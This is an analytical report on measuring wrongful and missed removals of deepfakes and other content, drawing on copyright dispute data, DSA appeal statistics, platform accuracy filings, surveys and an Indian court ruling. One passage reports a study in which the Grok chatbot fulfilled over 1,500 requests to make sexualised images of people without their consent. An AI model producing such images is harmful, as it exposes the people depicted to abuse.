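| Delegated additions | The French list grew from six to 118 domains | The Sadhguru plaintiffs can name further accounts and videos |
| Short deadlines | Italian providers have 30 minutes and make no prior check | Indian platforms have three hours to act on official directions |
| Secrecy | Italian site owners did not know that they were on the list | Platforms need not publish their mistaken removals under the Take It Down Act, India's amendments or the Sadhguru order |
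| Weak correction | Affected Italian domains remained so for about 320 days on average | None of the three creates a new appeal for people whose lawful uploads a platform removes |

All four parallels are analogies, and even the site-blocking studies do not show how much each feature contributes to the damage, because none of them compared systems that differed in only one feature. In France, for example, there were few complaints about overblocking. Sommese and colleagues think this was probably because the blocks were temporary, but France's regulator also used to verify claims before providers blocked a stream.

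The analogy is limited for deadlines. India's three-hour deadline makes a careful investigation difficult, but an employee could watch a short video of Pike well within that time, whereas Italy's system requires no check at all. Old blocks are also mainly a problem for accounts and web addresses, because an address can pass from a pirate to an accountant, while a stored copy of the fraudulent advertisement will always match the same advertisement.

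The incentives in site blocking apply more directly to synthetic media, because the threshold rule covers anyone who chooses what to block. Two bills introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 would allow court orders against foreign pirate sites. The DEFEND IP Act would let the owner of a wrongly blocked site ask the court to change the order, but would offer no compensation. The American Copyright Protection Act would offer up to $250,000 if the rights holder caused the error. That would give the rights holder a reason to check an address before submitting it, and a similar payment could give Pike's office a reason to watch a video before reporting it.

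Secrecy would be an even greater obstacle to measuring errors in deepfake removal. The Twente researchers could open the blocked websites from outside Italy and see that one belonged to a car mechanic. If someone leaked a list of links to videos that a platform had deleted as deepfakes of Pike, the links would no longer work, and researchers would need surviving copies to find out which videos were real.

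## Appeal records and what they reveal about error rates

Appeals are an obvious place to look for wrongful removals, because someone whose video a platform has deleted usually still has a copy and knows whether it is real. Platforms receive many millions of appeals a year and publish how many succeed. But most people never appeal, and a successful appeal does not always mean the platform was wrong.

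### Disputes over YouTube's copyright claims

The largest record comes from Content ID, YouTube's copyright matching system. Rights holders supply reference files, and the software compares uploads with them. When it finds a match, it makes a claim for the rights holder, who can block the video, take its advertising revenue or track its viewing figures. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, there were 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and 67.42% of the disputes ended in the uploader's favour.

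Rights holders chose to take the revenue in more than 90% of claims, so most claims left the video online. However, YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* explains that YouTube blocks any Short (a brief vertical video) longer than a minute while a claim on it is active, whatever the rights holder chose.

Suppose the comedian's sketch of Joan Pike singing the budget contains a few bars of a commercial opera recording, and Content ID claims the sketch for the record company. If the comedian disputes the claim, the company has 30 days to release it, reinstate it or request the video's removal. If the company does not answer, the claim lapses and YouTube counts the dispute as a success for the comedian. If the company reinstates the claim, he can appeal. The company then has seven days to release the claim or file a formal removal request, and if it does not answer, YouTube again counts this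 as a success for him. After a removal, he can send a counter-notice, and YouTube restores the video unless the company shows within ten business days that it has gone to court.

In the second half of 2023, claimants rejected 1.4 million disputes, and uploaders appealed only 6% of those rejections. In 2025, uploaders who appealed won 75% of the time. They probably had stronger cases than those who gave up, but some who gave up would presumably have won too. Only 10,698 claims reached the counter-notice stage that year, and fewer than 1% of these led to a lawsuit.

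### From successful disputes to an error rate

Successful disputes came to about 8.7 million, or 0.35% of all claims. Let m be the share of these successes in which the claim really was a mistake, and d the share of wrongly claimed uploaders who dispute and win. The share of all claims that were mistaken is then

error rate = 0.35% × m / d

Nobody outside YouTube knows what share of successful disputes involve a mistaken claim (m), or what share of wronged uploaders dispute and win (d). If every successful dispute involves a mistaken claim, the error rate is about 3.5% when one wronged uploader in ten disputes and wins, and about 1% when one in three does. Some successful disputes involve valid claims, because a rights holder may not respond to the dispute.

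| Wronged uploaders who dispute and win | Error rate if every success marks a mistake | Error rate if half do |
|---|---:|---:|
| One in three | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| One in ten | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| One in 50 | 17% | 9% |

The dispute record is equally consistent with every figure in this table. Surveys of people's willingness to appeal might narrow the range, but stated willingness is weak evidence of whether people actually appealed.

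When YouTube published its first figures of this kind, Paul Keller (2021) concluded in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* that overblocking is real. That conclusion is safe, because even if only a tenth of the successes in 2025 reflected mistakes, there were almost 900,000 mistaken claims that year. But whether mistakes are common depends on d.

People's readiness to dispute also depends on what they stand to lose. Uploaders contested 9.9% of the removals that copyright owners requested through YouTube's public web form, about 20 times the rate for Content ID claims. The form attracts more abuse, and YouTube judged more than 6% of requests to be probable false claims of ownership. But a removal also takes the video down and can put a strike on the uploader's account, while a hobbyist with no advertising income loses nothing when Content ID diverts the revenue. Many of the objections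 were also weak. In the second half of 2023, YouTube rejected 76% of counter-notices because they lacked required details or did not explain the uploader's right to use the material.

YouTube reported that uploaders disputed 0.97% of the claims that rights holders made by hand in that half-year and 0.42% of the automated ones. The higher rate for manual claims may mean that people make more mistakes than the software, as they did in the audit by Urban and colleagues. But it may also be higher because rights holders use manual claims for what the software missed, including very brief excerpts, where fair use is more likely.

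One mistake can also produce thousands of wrong claims. YouTube describes a news channel that submitted public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover as its own reference file. Content ID then made claims against other channels that had used the footage, including NASA's. Similarly, if a platform wrongly stored Pike's corridor recording as a known deepfake, every copy would match and each uploader would have to appeal separately.

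Researchers can avoid relying on disputes by uploading videos whose copyright status they already know. *Out of Tune*, by Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, did this with several thousand private uploads to YouTube. Such tests can find mistakes that ordinary uploaders would not bother to contest. Neither dispute records nor test uploads give an error rate that applies to deepfake detection, because the mistakes made by YouTube's Content ID mostly concern ownership and permission.

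### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, lets users appeal to the platform for free. They can contest removals, account suspensions, limits on visibility or payments, and refusals to act on content they reported. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that users contested 165 million decisions in two years and that platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million.

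*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blogger's analysis of the companies' official filings, finds that large platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025. That average covers very different businesses, with rates of 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the shopping site SHEIN. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints and disclosed no outcomes.

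According to figures in Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), YouTube reversed 56% of the complaints it decided in the first half of 2025, or 40% including complaints about advertisements. Most of the reversals outside advertising concerned payments to creators. In the next six months, the number of complaints roughly tripled and the reversal rate fell below 10%.

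YouTube's decisions are very unlikely to have become four times as accurate in six months. A new reporting template took effect in between and may have changed what YouTube counted. YouTube also reported 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the second half of the year, so a large number of baseless complaints could account for much of the apparent improvement.

### Independent reviewers

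The DSA also lets users take disputes to certified outside bodies, whose decisions are not binding. The largest set of results is in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*, which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre made 10,285 decisions, but in 7,378 it ruled for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. Platforms lost 88% of cases if these defaults are included, and 59% of the 2,907 cases where the Centre saw the content.

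| Dispute | Cases the Centre reviewed | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Platform removed the item | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left the item up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended the account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Three civil society groups that monitor hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases about items left up, and the Centre agreed with them 68% of the time. Such groups presumably submit posts they are confident about, so the 63% does not show that platforms leave up more than they should remove, or that they get most such decisions wrong.

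The Centre has no separate category for synthetic media, and it does not accept disputes about impersonation, which would exclude many complaints about deepfakes. The closest categories it covers are fraud and misinformation. It overturned most of the fraud decisions (19 of 33 removals and 36 of 45 decisions to leave an item up) but upheld most of the misinformation decisions (all 12 removals and 214 of 310 decisions to leave an item up).

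The Centre describes one case that clearly involved a deepfake. Somebody had used AI to give a real newsreader a false voiceover about Russian missile attacks on Ukraine, with matching lip movements. The Centre ruled in March 2026 or soon after that the video broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content, but it was still online in mid-April.

Another body, User Rights in Berlin, disagreed with platforms more often. Eder, Russo and colleagues, two of whom work at User Rights, report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that it found 84.4% of platform decisions unjustified, or 72.1% when counting only cases where it carried out a substantive legal review. The difference between 72% and the Centre's 59% could come from the platforms involved, the kinds of dispute each body accepts, or the reviewers.

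### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

In the invented month from the first section, Pike's platform removed 990 videos, 360 of them (36%) wrongly. Suppose it decides every appeal correctly, and 36 wronged uploaders and 14 swindlers appeal. The overturn rate is then 36 out of 50, or 72%. If the swindlers automate their appeals and send 324 instead, the overturn rate falls to 10%, even though the platform has made the same mistakes.

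In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy examines Meta's appeal figures. In late 2024, Meta's enforcement actions against nudity roughly doubled in a quarter, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. Davy takes this as a sign that Meta was wrongly removing more than before, but he does not try to calculate what share of removals were wrong, because people and groups differ in how willing they are to appeal. A sudden change in successful appeals can therefore be a useful warning when a platform adopts a new detector, provided the platform has not also changed how it counts them.

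People also need to know that they can appeal and what to argue. If the comedian's notice mentions only "synthetic media", he may never learn that the court exempted parody, and may think he has no case because his sketch is synthetic. Appeals Centre Europe complains that platforms have made no progress in telling users about bodies like itself. Many of the orders and laws against deepfakes do not require platforms to notify the uploader.

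The overturn rate depends just as much on who decides the appeal. Content ID sends a dispute to the company that made the claim, and an internal appeal goes back to the platform. If the platform's reviewers rely on the detector's score, they will repeat its mistake. If they judge by eye and do no better than the volunteers tested by Tan and colleagues, who rejected 36% of authentic images, more than a third of people who appeal over an authentic recording will lose. The overturn rate would then understate the detector's errors on recordings like the one from the corridor, where a mistake may do the most harm.

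A reviewer also needs a rule to apply. Appeals Centre Europe asks whether a platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. This is a reasonable test of a platform's moderation, but a court order may differ from the policy in what it forbids or protects.

### The accuracy figures platforms publish

The DSA also requires platforms to publish figures on their accuracy. Platforms must report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation using the template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). Precision is the share of flagged items that broke the law or the platform's rules. The largest platforms first used the template for the second half of 2025, and *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* compiles their overall figures.

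| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

None of these figures isolates synthetic media. The regulation requires platforms to use separate rows for each type of moderation system, so a dedicated deepfake classifier should apparently have its own. But its instructions on accuracy include no category for synthetic media. The EU's central database of moderation decisions has one, but platforms have used it too inconsistently for it to identify synthetic media cases. X applied it to almost all of its roughly 218,000 entries, while TikTok never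 used it.

Few items broke YouTube's rules, so its software for moderating users' content was 98.9% accurate even though it caught only 0.15% of the violations. The 0.15% figure is puzzling because Google had earlier reported that automated systems detect "the overwhelming majority" of violating content. YouTube may have counted only what the software removed without human review.

The three figures can also be checked against one another. Call them A, P and R, and suppose they describe a single test set in which a share π of the items broke the rules. The software missed π(1 − R) of the items and wrongly flagged πR(1 − P)/P. These are all its mistakes, so

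1 − A = π × [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

For TikTok, π is about 0.96, so almost everything in such a test set broke the rules. By contrast, TikTok removes only about 0.5% of uploaded videos worldwide, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The software would have wrongly flagged roughly 60% of the few harmless items in the set. This figure doesn't measure TikTok's false-positive rate on ordinary uploads, because the set probably included harmless items only if they had already looked suspicious. A platform can therefore report 97.6% precision without revealing how often it flags an ordinary video.

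Snapchat's figures do not fit the equation. Its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 89% on the same test set, but Snapchat reported 84%. It may have combined results from several classifiers or samples.

Appeals provide another check on TikTok's reported precision. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* describes the 97.6% figure as the share of automated decisions later confirmed as accurate, which leaves 2.4% that were wrong. TikTok reported about 259 million actions on its own initiative under its rules in the EU. If 2.4% of these were mistakes, there were about 6.2 million. In the same half-year, TikTok reversed its decisions after about 7 million complaints, which is more than the estimated total of mistakes, and not every wronged user would have complained. The reversals may include partial ones, decisions by human moderators and refusals to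 act on a report, and TikTok may have restored some items that it was entitled to remove. If these do not explain the difference, the precision figure is too high.

Published accuracy also depends on the definition used. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, before the common template applied, and 91.8% for the next six months. In its own report for the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported precision of just over 90% for Facebook and 87% for Instagram, lower than the 96% and 97% in its EU filings, which cover automated moderation.

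Davy called the accuracy information that platforms had by then published under the DSA "essentially meaningless". The new template addresses part of his criticism by including precision and recall. These figures would be useful if platforms explained how they chose their samples, who checked them and how often the checkers disagreed.

### When an appeal comes too late

Even a platform that corrects every mistake on appeal may do so too late. Suppose the comedian's sketch would lose half of its remaining audience every 12 hours, and the platform removes it as soon as he posts it. If the platform restores it after a day, it can still reach a quarter of its original audience. After three days, it can reach fewer than 2%. This rate of decline is invented, and the comedian could draw some viewers back by announcing the sketch's return, but by then the budget would no longer be in the news.

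Internal appeals can be quick enough to help. In the first half of 2025, YouTube handled complaints in a median of less than a day. Outside review is much slower, averaging 65 days at Appeals Centre Europe, and a rights holder can take 30 days to answer a Content ID dispute. Removals tend to come soon after posting. In late 2025, TikTok took down 93.4% of the flagged videos within 24 hours of posting, which limits the damage from fraud but means that most mistaken removals happen while a video is still gaining viewers.

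Winning an appeal does not guarantee that the content is restored either. Eder and colleagues report that the outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in almost 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta's platforms. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in the cases brought by the three civil society groups, but knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

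A slow appeal is worthwhile when an item keeps its value. A Czech photographer whose artistic nude Meta had removed from Facebook appealed to the Centre in December 2025, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. Footage of an atrocity could remain important evidence for decades, as long as the platform has kept a copy. Lost advertising revenue can be repaid. A slow appeal helps much less with the corridor recording on the eve of an election, or with a fraudulent advertisement that a platform has left up.

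Some appeals could be heard before publication. YouTube checks videos for Content ID matches during the upload and lets the uploader dispute a claim before publishing. A platform could do the same with a deepfake detector, which would help a comedian who finished a sketch early and got a prompt answer. It would do little for someone with a recording of that morning's events. In that case, the platform could leave the video up with a notice that its origin is disputed or, before a vote, move political recordings to the front of the appeals queue.

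A platform with fast and reliable appeals can also justify a lower threshold for removal, because its mistakes do less harm to speakers. But under India's seven-day limit for resolving uploaders' complaints, the sketch could lose nearly all its audience before the platform restored it.

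## Surveys of wrongly removed speakers and of people depicted in deepfakes

Appeal records leave out people who never appeal, and they don't show how an error affected someone. To fill these gaps, researchers have asked people about losing an upload or appearing in a deepfake. Most of the evidence about speakers again comes from copyright enforcement.

### What people expect to do after a takedown

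For *Privacy and Legal Automation* (2019), Jon Penney asked 1,296 members of a survey panel to imagine that they or a friend had received a copyright notice and lost something they had posted. Only 34% said they would challenge a takedown they believed was mistaken. 75% said the notice would make them less likely to speak or write about certain topics online, and 72% said it would make them less likely to share things they had made.

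Women were less willing than men to challenge a mistaken takedown, and so were people with strong privacy concerns. If a platform wrongly removed equal numbers of videos by men and women, men would probably get more of theirs back, and the platform's overturn rate would not show the difference.

The scenarios were hypothetical, and people are often poor judges of what they would do. A panel member with nothing at stake may say he would accept a removal, then fight hard when he loses a video he spent a week making. He may also overstate how cautious he would become, especially if the questionnaire has just suggested ways to be cautious.

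Some of the reluctance probably comes from not knowing the law. In a survey of fan creators summarised in Copyright Evidence's *Fiesler and Zacher (2021)*, about 75% were unfamiliar with the American copyright law that governs takedowns, and even those who knew of it could not describe it properly. Penney found that legal information can reduce the chilling effect.

### Fewer tweets after a notice

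Matias, Mou and colleagues (2023) found in *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?* that Twitter accounts posted 3.2% less after a real copyright notice. They analyzed 5,171,111 tweets from 9,818 accounts that had received notices from automated enforcement systems. Their interrupted time series analysis estimates each account's trend before the notice and tests whether posting departs from it afterwards. The accounts' daily number of tweets had been rising before the notice and fell afterwards.

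Because each account is compared with its own past, the result can't be due to lasting differences between people who receive notices and people who don't. But something else that changed at about the same time could explain it. For example, a football fan might post more and more during a tournament, include a clip of a goal, receive a notice, and then post less because the tournament has ended. The figures would look the same as if the notice had silenced him. Posting rose before the notices, which makes this a real possibility, though it seems unlikely to explain the whole effect.

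A study of takedowns would benefit from a comparison group. *Legal Threats and Online Dissent*, by Magesan, Morales and Muço, used one to study a 2020 Turkish law that required social media companies to give the government user data on request. It compared Twitter users who had publicly criticised the law with users the law was unlikely to affect, such as celebrities. A takedown study could compare accounts that had just received a notice with similar accounts that received theirs some months later.

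A 3.2% fall would mean about ten fewer tweets a month for someone who tweets ten times a day. This can be consistent with Penney's much larger figure of 75%, which is a share of people, not posts. If three quarters of the account holders each cut their posting by about 4%, the average would fall by roughly 3%. The average could also include a few people who stopped posting altogether.

### Blocked uploads in France

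The French culture ministry published a survey of people who had uploads blocked by platforms. Mochon, Humbert and colleagues (2020), in *Vers une application effective du droit d’auteur sur les plateformes numériques*, report that 13% of people who shared audio or video had at least some of it blocked on copyright grounds. This group made up about 4% of French internet users. The polling company OpinionWay then questioned 285 of them in detail in late 2019. With so few respondents, percentages from these interviews could easily be off by five or six points.

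An English summary of the survey states that 58% of blocked people challenged their last block and that the platform restored the upload in 56% of those cases. From this it calculates that more than 700,000 French people had suffered an unjustified block. The French report instead puts the share who challenged at 56%, and states that a third of blocked people reached a satisfactory outcome, either because the platform restored the upload or because they came to accept that the block was right. Since 56% of 58% is also about a third, the summary's success figure may include people who accepted the block. If so, 700,000 would be too high as a count of successful challenges.

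It isn't a ceiling on mistakes either, because 44% of blocked people never challenged. Their reasons varied, and some gave more than one.

| Reason for not challenging the last block | Share of those who did not challenge |
|---|---:|
| Saw no point | 37% |
| Understood why the platform had blocked the upload | 30% |
| Felt certain of losing | 23% |
| Found the procedure complicated | 20% |
| Did not know whom to contact | 14% |
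| Did not know how | 11% |
| Feared losing the account | 8% |
| Feared being put on file | 5% |

Only the second reason suggests that the platform was right. People who felt certain of losing may have had weak cases, or they may have misunderstood the law. In the wider survey of internet users, 45% wrongly thought that posting a parody required permission, which would discourage justified challenges, while 67% wrongly thought that they could post other people's work if they credited the author, which would encourage hopeless ones. Because people misunderstand the law in these ways, the share of blocked people who thought their last block unjustified (37%) isn't an error rate.

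More than half of the French users who had been blocked challenged the block, while a third of Penney's panel said they would. YouTube uploaders dispute a far smaller share of Content ID claims, but most claims leave the video online. The French rate may be higher because the respondents had actually lost something. They were also recalling their most recent block, and people may remember a block better if they fought it.

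### Creators suspected of using AI

There is much less evidence about people whose own work was mistaken for AI output. In 2024 Instagram put a "Made with AI" label on real photographs. One was by Eric Paré, who makes light paintings on a Bolivian salt flat, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram's 'Made With AI' Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024). He had also posted a picture of the back of his camera showing the same image. Such cases show that real work was wrongly labeled, but not how often.

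Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 professional artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Some said they feared false accusations of using AI. One now records the making of most pieces as proof, having seen other artists wrongly accused. Another, a scientific illustrator, called being caught with AI art "a death sentence" in any serious field, because art directors would blacklist the artist at once. The survey doesn't give a rate of false accusations, and it could not have produced a reliable one, because the researchers recruited mainly through social media and their own contacts, and 99% of the respondents disliked generative AI.

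False positives burden even artists who are never accused, because they spend time recording. A count of wrongful removals would not include that time.

In Chinese communities where people commission drawings, artists accused of using AI can try to clear themselves through a livestreamed bet. Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026), in *But Can You Draw It Live?*, interviewed 17 people who had taken part. The accuser chooses a subject, the artist draws it on camera, and community members vote on whether the earlier work was made with AI. Each side may stake two or three times the price of the commission. Only three of the 17 were accused artists. Two of them had lost, and the third, whose contest was cancelled, later reported online bullying to the police. The artist won none of the finished contests that the 17 described. These losses don't show that the accusations were true, because a livestream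 can't prove how somebody made an earlier picture. The researchers also warn that their sample may underrepresent artists who won.

An illustrator whose work is wrongly flagged can demonstrate the skill again, but the person who filmed Joan Pike in the corridor saying that her tax plan is a con cannot ask her to repeat it. The best alternative evidence is the original file on the phone, which the person may have deleted or may not want to hand over.

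Suspicion may also fall more heavily on some artists than others. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) cites research suggesting that pressure on artists to avoid AI has disproportionately affected Black and nonwhite authors, and that newcomers without a signature style are more likely to be accused of using it. If moderators share these suspicions, the people least able to prove they made their work will be asked to prove it most often.

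### How many people sexual deepfakes affect

About 7% of adults in Australia, Britain and the United States have experienced AI-generated image-based abuse since turning 18, according to a survey of more than 7,200 people, led by RMIT University in Melbourne. The abuse includes making or altering intimate images without consent, sharing them, and threatening to release them (Xinhua, *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse*, 2026). Almost 87% of the victims reported at least one effect on their health, relationships, work or finances.

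Men reported the abuse far more often than women (10.2% vs. 3.8%), but women reported worse effects, including fear for their safety. If about half the sample were women, nearly three quarters of the victims surveyed were men, and the 87% figure would mostly reflect men's experience.

The higher rate among men is surprising, because the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that fake pornographic content overwhelmingly targets women and girls. But earlier surveys of image-based abuse in general also differ on which gender is more affected. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) reviews them and finds mixed results for sharing intimate images without consent. For taking such images without consent, all three existing studies found men disproportionately affected, with overall rates from 10.7% to 33.2%.

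False answers could also distort the RMIT figures. Xinhua does not say how the university found its respondents, and many online surveys use panels that anyone can join. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Atske, 2026) reports Pew Research Center findings that no single method reliably solves the problem of bogus respondents on such panels. False answers especially distort estimates of rare experiences. If the true rate were 4%, and 3% of respondents ticked "yes" to everything, the survey would show about 7%.

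Audits of websites avoid this problem and show a very different gender split. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) searched for 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU and found 138 women and nine men depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. That is about one woman in 14 and one man in 500. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) checked all 720 members of the European Parliament against 200 websites and found 46 women, or about one woman in six, and four men.

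"Associated with" is a broad category, however. Only eight of the 50 members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual imagery that was online at the time, or about one woman member in 35. Another 22 members had pages that placed their biography or portrait beside a link to an app for making fake nudes. For 37, a search engine still listed a page whose content may have disappeared or may never have existed. The categories overlap. A woman whose portrait appears beside a link to one of these apps has good reason to be alarmed, but her case does not show that a platform missed a deepfake.

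The surveys and audits probably give different results on gender partly because they cover different events. A survey would pick up a threat sent privately to a young man, which an audit of public websites would miss. A politician who has never searched for her name on such sites would appear in an audit but might answer "no" in a survey.

Fontana and colleagues studied sexualised images that Grok made on X. They first used software to find conversations in which the chatbot had fulfilled a request for such an image without the consent of the person shown. The software flagged 2,643 conversations, and human reviewers confirmed 1,526 (58%). In 57 of those, the user claimed to be the person shown and may have consented. The total counts conversations rather than people, and one person could be the target of many.

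### Delay, reposting and reporting

Quick removal should help victims because fewer people see and copy the image, but none of these surveys and audits measures how much harm each extra hour does. A victim whose colleagues saw a fake nude in the first hour may suffer most of the harm before any deadline expires, while another may suffer most from never knowing when the image will reappear.

Shultz found that Google still returned 47 records from a website known for sexual deepfakes when the audit searched for parliamentarians more than a month after the authorities had seized the site. Visitors could no longer open the pages, but anyone who searched for one of these politicians could still learn that the pages had existed. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to drop every result for a seized website automatically.

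They also criticise European law for leaving victims to find the images and report them. Searching for the images is a burden even when reporting works, and reporting can fail, as it did in the audit of X and for the Scottish councillor. An order requiring platforms to search for new deepfakes would relieve victims of some of this work, which is probably the best argument for broad orders.

A perfect detector on the large platforms would bring less benefit than the prevalence figures suggest, because most sexual deepfakes of this kind are on small sites, often abroad, according to Shultz and colleagues. It also wouldn't stop someone from making an image at home and threatening to send it to the victim's employer. Shultz and colleagues found that exposure was no lower in countries with laws specifically against deepfakes, and they attribute this to weak enforcement. Countries with a worse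 problem may also have legislated sooner, and Italy's offence dates only from October 2025.

Labels don't solve the problem either. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that a person shown in an AI-made intimate image may be harmed even when viewers know the image is AI-made. A label might keep a pensioner from losing money to the fraudulent advertisement, but it wouldn't make Pike any less exposed by a fake nude.

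### Losses from fraud

Money lost to deepfake fraud should be easier to measure than humiliation or fear. A sound estimate would need a reliable count of victims, including those too embarrassed to come forward, and evidence that the fraudsters used a deepfake. It would also need to subtract what they would have stolen using an ordinary photograph and an invented quotation. If pensioners lost €1 million to Pike's advertisement, and would have lost €700,000 to a version with a still photograph of her, the deepfake accounts for €300,000 of the loss.

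In a nationally representative survey of 1,403 British adults, cited in the *International AI Safety Report*, women were significantly more likely than men to fear both deepfake scams and deepfake pornography. Fear is a real harm, and it may lead people to post fewer pictures of themselves or avoid public life. But surveys of fear cannot replace an estimate of how much people have lost to deepfakes and how much of that loss faster removal would have prevented.

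### Whether one error is worse than the other

Officials sometimes argue that a miss is plainly a worse error than a wrongful block. In a second report for the French culture ministry, *Les outils de reconnaissance des contenus sur les plateformes numériques de partage*, Mochon, Goin and colleagues (2021) argue this about copyright filters. They say a missed upload does serious and irreversible damage because others can copy it and the copies can't be recalled, while a wrongful block is temporary because the user can complain and the platform can quickly lift it.

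The first French survey undermines the second half of this argument, because a block is temporary only if somebody contests it, and 44% of blocked people had not contested their last one. Communia, a digital rights association, reports that when the ministry presented the report, the head of the European Commission's copyright unit objected that redress after the fact "is not enough" and that platforms must consider lawful uses before they block.

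The first half of the argument is stronger for sexual deepfakes than for copyright, because a film studio can recover lost sales while a victim cannot make people forget what they saw. But the surveys don't show how many times worse a missed deepfake is than a wrongful removal, because the harms they record have no common measure. Those to speakers include unsent tweets, uncontested blocks and hours spent recording one's work, and those to depicted people include damaged health, lost work and fear for their safety. The 87% of victims who reported an effect may include both someone who slept badly for a week and someone who left a job.

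Researchers could measure both kinds of error in a common unit by asking people how much they would pay to avoid each one, but the answers would depend on wealth. A rich minister would pay more than a poor comedian to avoid the same distress. Surveys of speakers or victims would also miss the voters who never hear the corridor recording and don't know that they have lost anything.

Without a common scale, a claim that a miss is ten times as bad as a wrongful removal is a value judgement. The threshold for removal is a 50% chance of a breach if the two errors are equally bad, but only 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad. Some decisions are the same across that whole range. An intimate image that is 90% likely to breach the order should come down, and a political video with a 0.5% chance should stay up. But many flagged videos will fall between 1% and 50%, where the decision depends on the value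 judgement.

A court or legislature can instead calculate how much worse a miss must be than a wrongful removal to justify a given policy. In the example of 10 million uploads, removing everything the detector flagged meant 184,500 wrongful removals for 4,500 correct ones. That policy is justified only if a miss is at least 41 times as bad as a wrongful removal. If the platform searches only videos that match Pike's face, the figure falls to about nine. A ratio of 41 may be easy to defend for a fake nude of a private person, but it is much harder to defend for a video of a minister discussing her tax plan. A platform that uses one threshold for all synthetic media applies the same ratio to both.

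## Court rulings and reported removals involving synthetic media

Under most of these laws and orders, a platform or a complainant decides which alleged deepfakes come down. In several recent cases in Delhi, judges reviewed the complainant's list themselves, and some ordered far fewer removals than the complainant wanted.

### Raghav Chadha's 52 documents

Raghav Chadha, a member of the upper house of India's parliament, left the Aam Aadmi Party for the Bharatiya Janata Party in April 2026. According to his lawsuit, anonymous users then began circulating AI-made videos and images that demeaned him. He sued the users, Meta and two other platforms, and asked for an order much like the one in Joan Pike's case. A platform would have 24 hours to remove a new deepfake, or something "identical or substantially similar" to an old one, after he reported it. As under the original Sadhguru injunction,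 the complainant would have searched for the material and made most of the legal judgements.

Justice Subramonium Prasad of the Delhi High Court ruled on the request for interim relief in *Raghav Chadha versus Ashok Kumar John Doe and Ors* (2026) on 1 July 2026, without deciding whether platforms should have the 24-hour duty. His preliminary view was that the case did not concern personality rights, which let people control the use of their name, face and voice. When he asked whether Chadha would press that claim, Chadha's lawyer dropped it and relied on defamation alone. The judge then set aside the requests that depended on personality rights, including the one for the 24-hour duty. He neither set aside nor granted a more general request that platforms act on Chadha's links without fresh court orders.

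The judge still had to decide whether 52 documents attached to the claim were defamatory enough to remove before trial. He applied a demanding test, starting from the old English rule against forbidding a libel in advance. He quoted a 2024 ruling in which India's Supreme Court warned against restraining publication before trial unless the material is malicious or "palpably false". He also cited cases holding that politicians must put up with more criticism than other people.

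Most of the documents seemed to the judge to be satire about Chadha's political decisions. Six contained explicit content that he called "profane and vulgar". He gave Meta and one other platform two weeks to take down those six and to give Chadha the subscriber details and IP logs of the accounts behind them. Jha, in *Raghav Chadha personality rights*, quotes the judge as saying in court that he had ordered five removals, but the written judgment lists six.

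The judge did not order any item removed merely because AI had made it. He condemned deepfakes that harm a person's dignity but described AI as a common means of voicing political opinions. He wrote that until legislation regulates most such content, courts have to examine whether a particular use goes too far.

### Why 46 of 52 is not an error rate

The judge left up 46 of the 52 documents, or 88%, but a platform enforcing a broad order would not necessarily be wrong 88% of the time.

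Chadha's side chose the documents, so they were not a random sample of what a platform had removed or a detector had flagged. His lawyers may have included weak items because a longer list had little downside. Another politician, whose face appeared mainly in investment frauds, could have submitted 52 items that all deserved removal.

The ruling was also only interim. The judge refused to remove the 46 items because Chadha had not yet shown enough, and Chadha could still prove at trial that some of them defamed him. The judge wrote that some of the 52 "reek of malice", without saying that he meant only the six.

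The result might also have been different if Chadha had pressed his personality rights. Other Delhi judges have ordered content removed because it used someone's name or face without permission, and they might have ordered the removal of more of the 46 items. The judgment does not establish how many of the 52 items were synthetic, because a defamation test does not depend on how an item was made.

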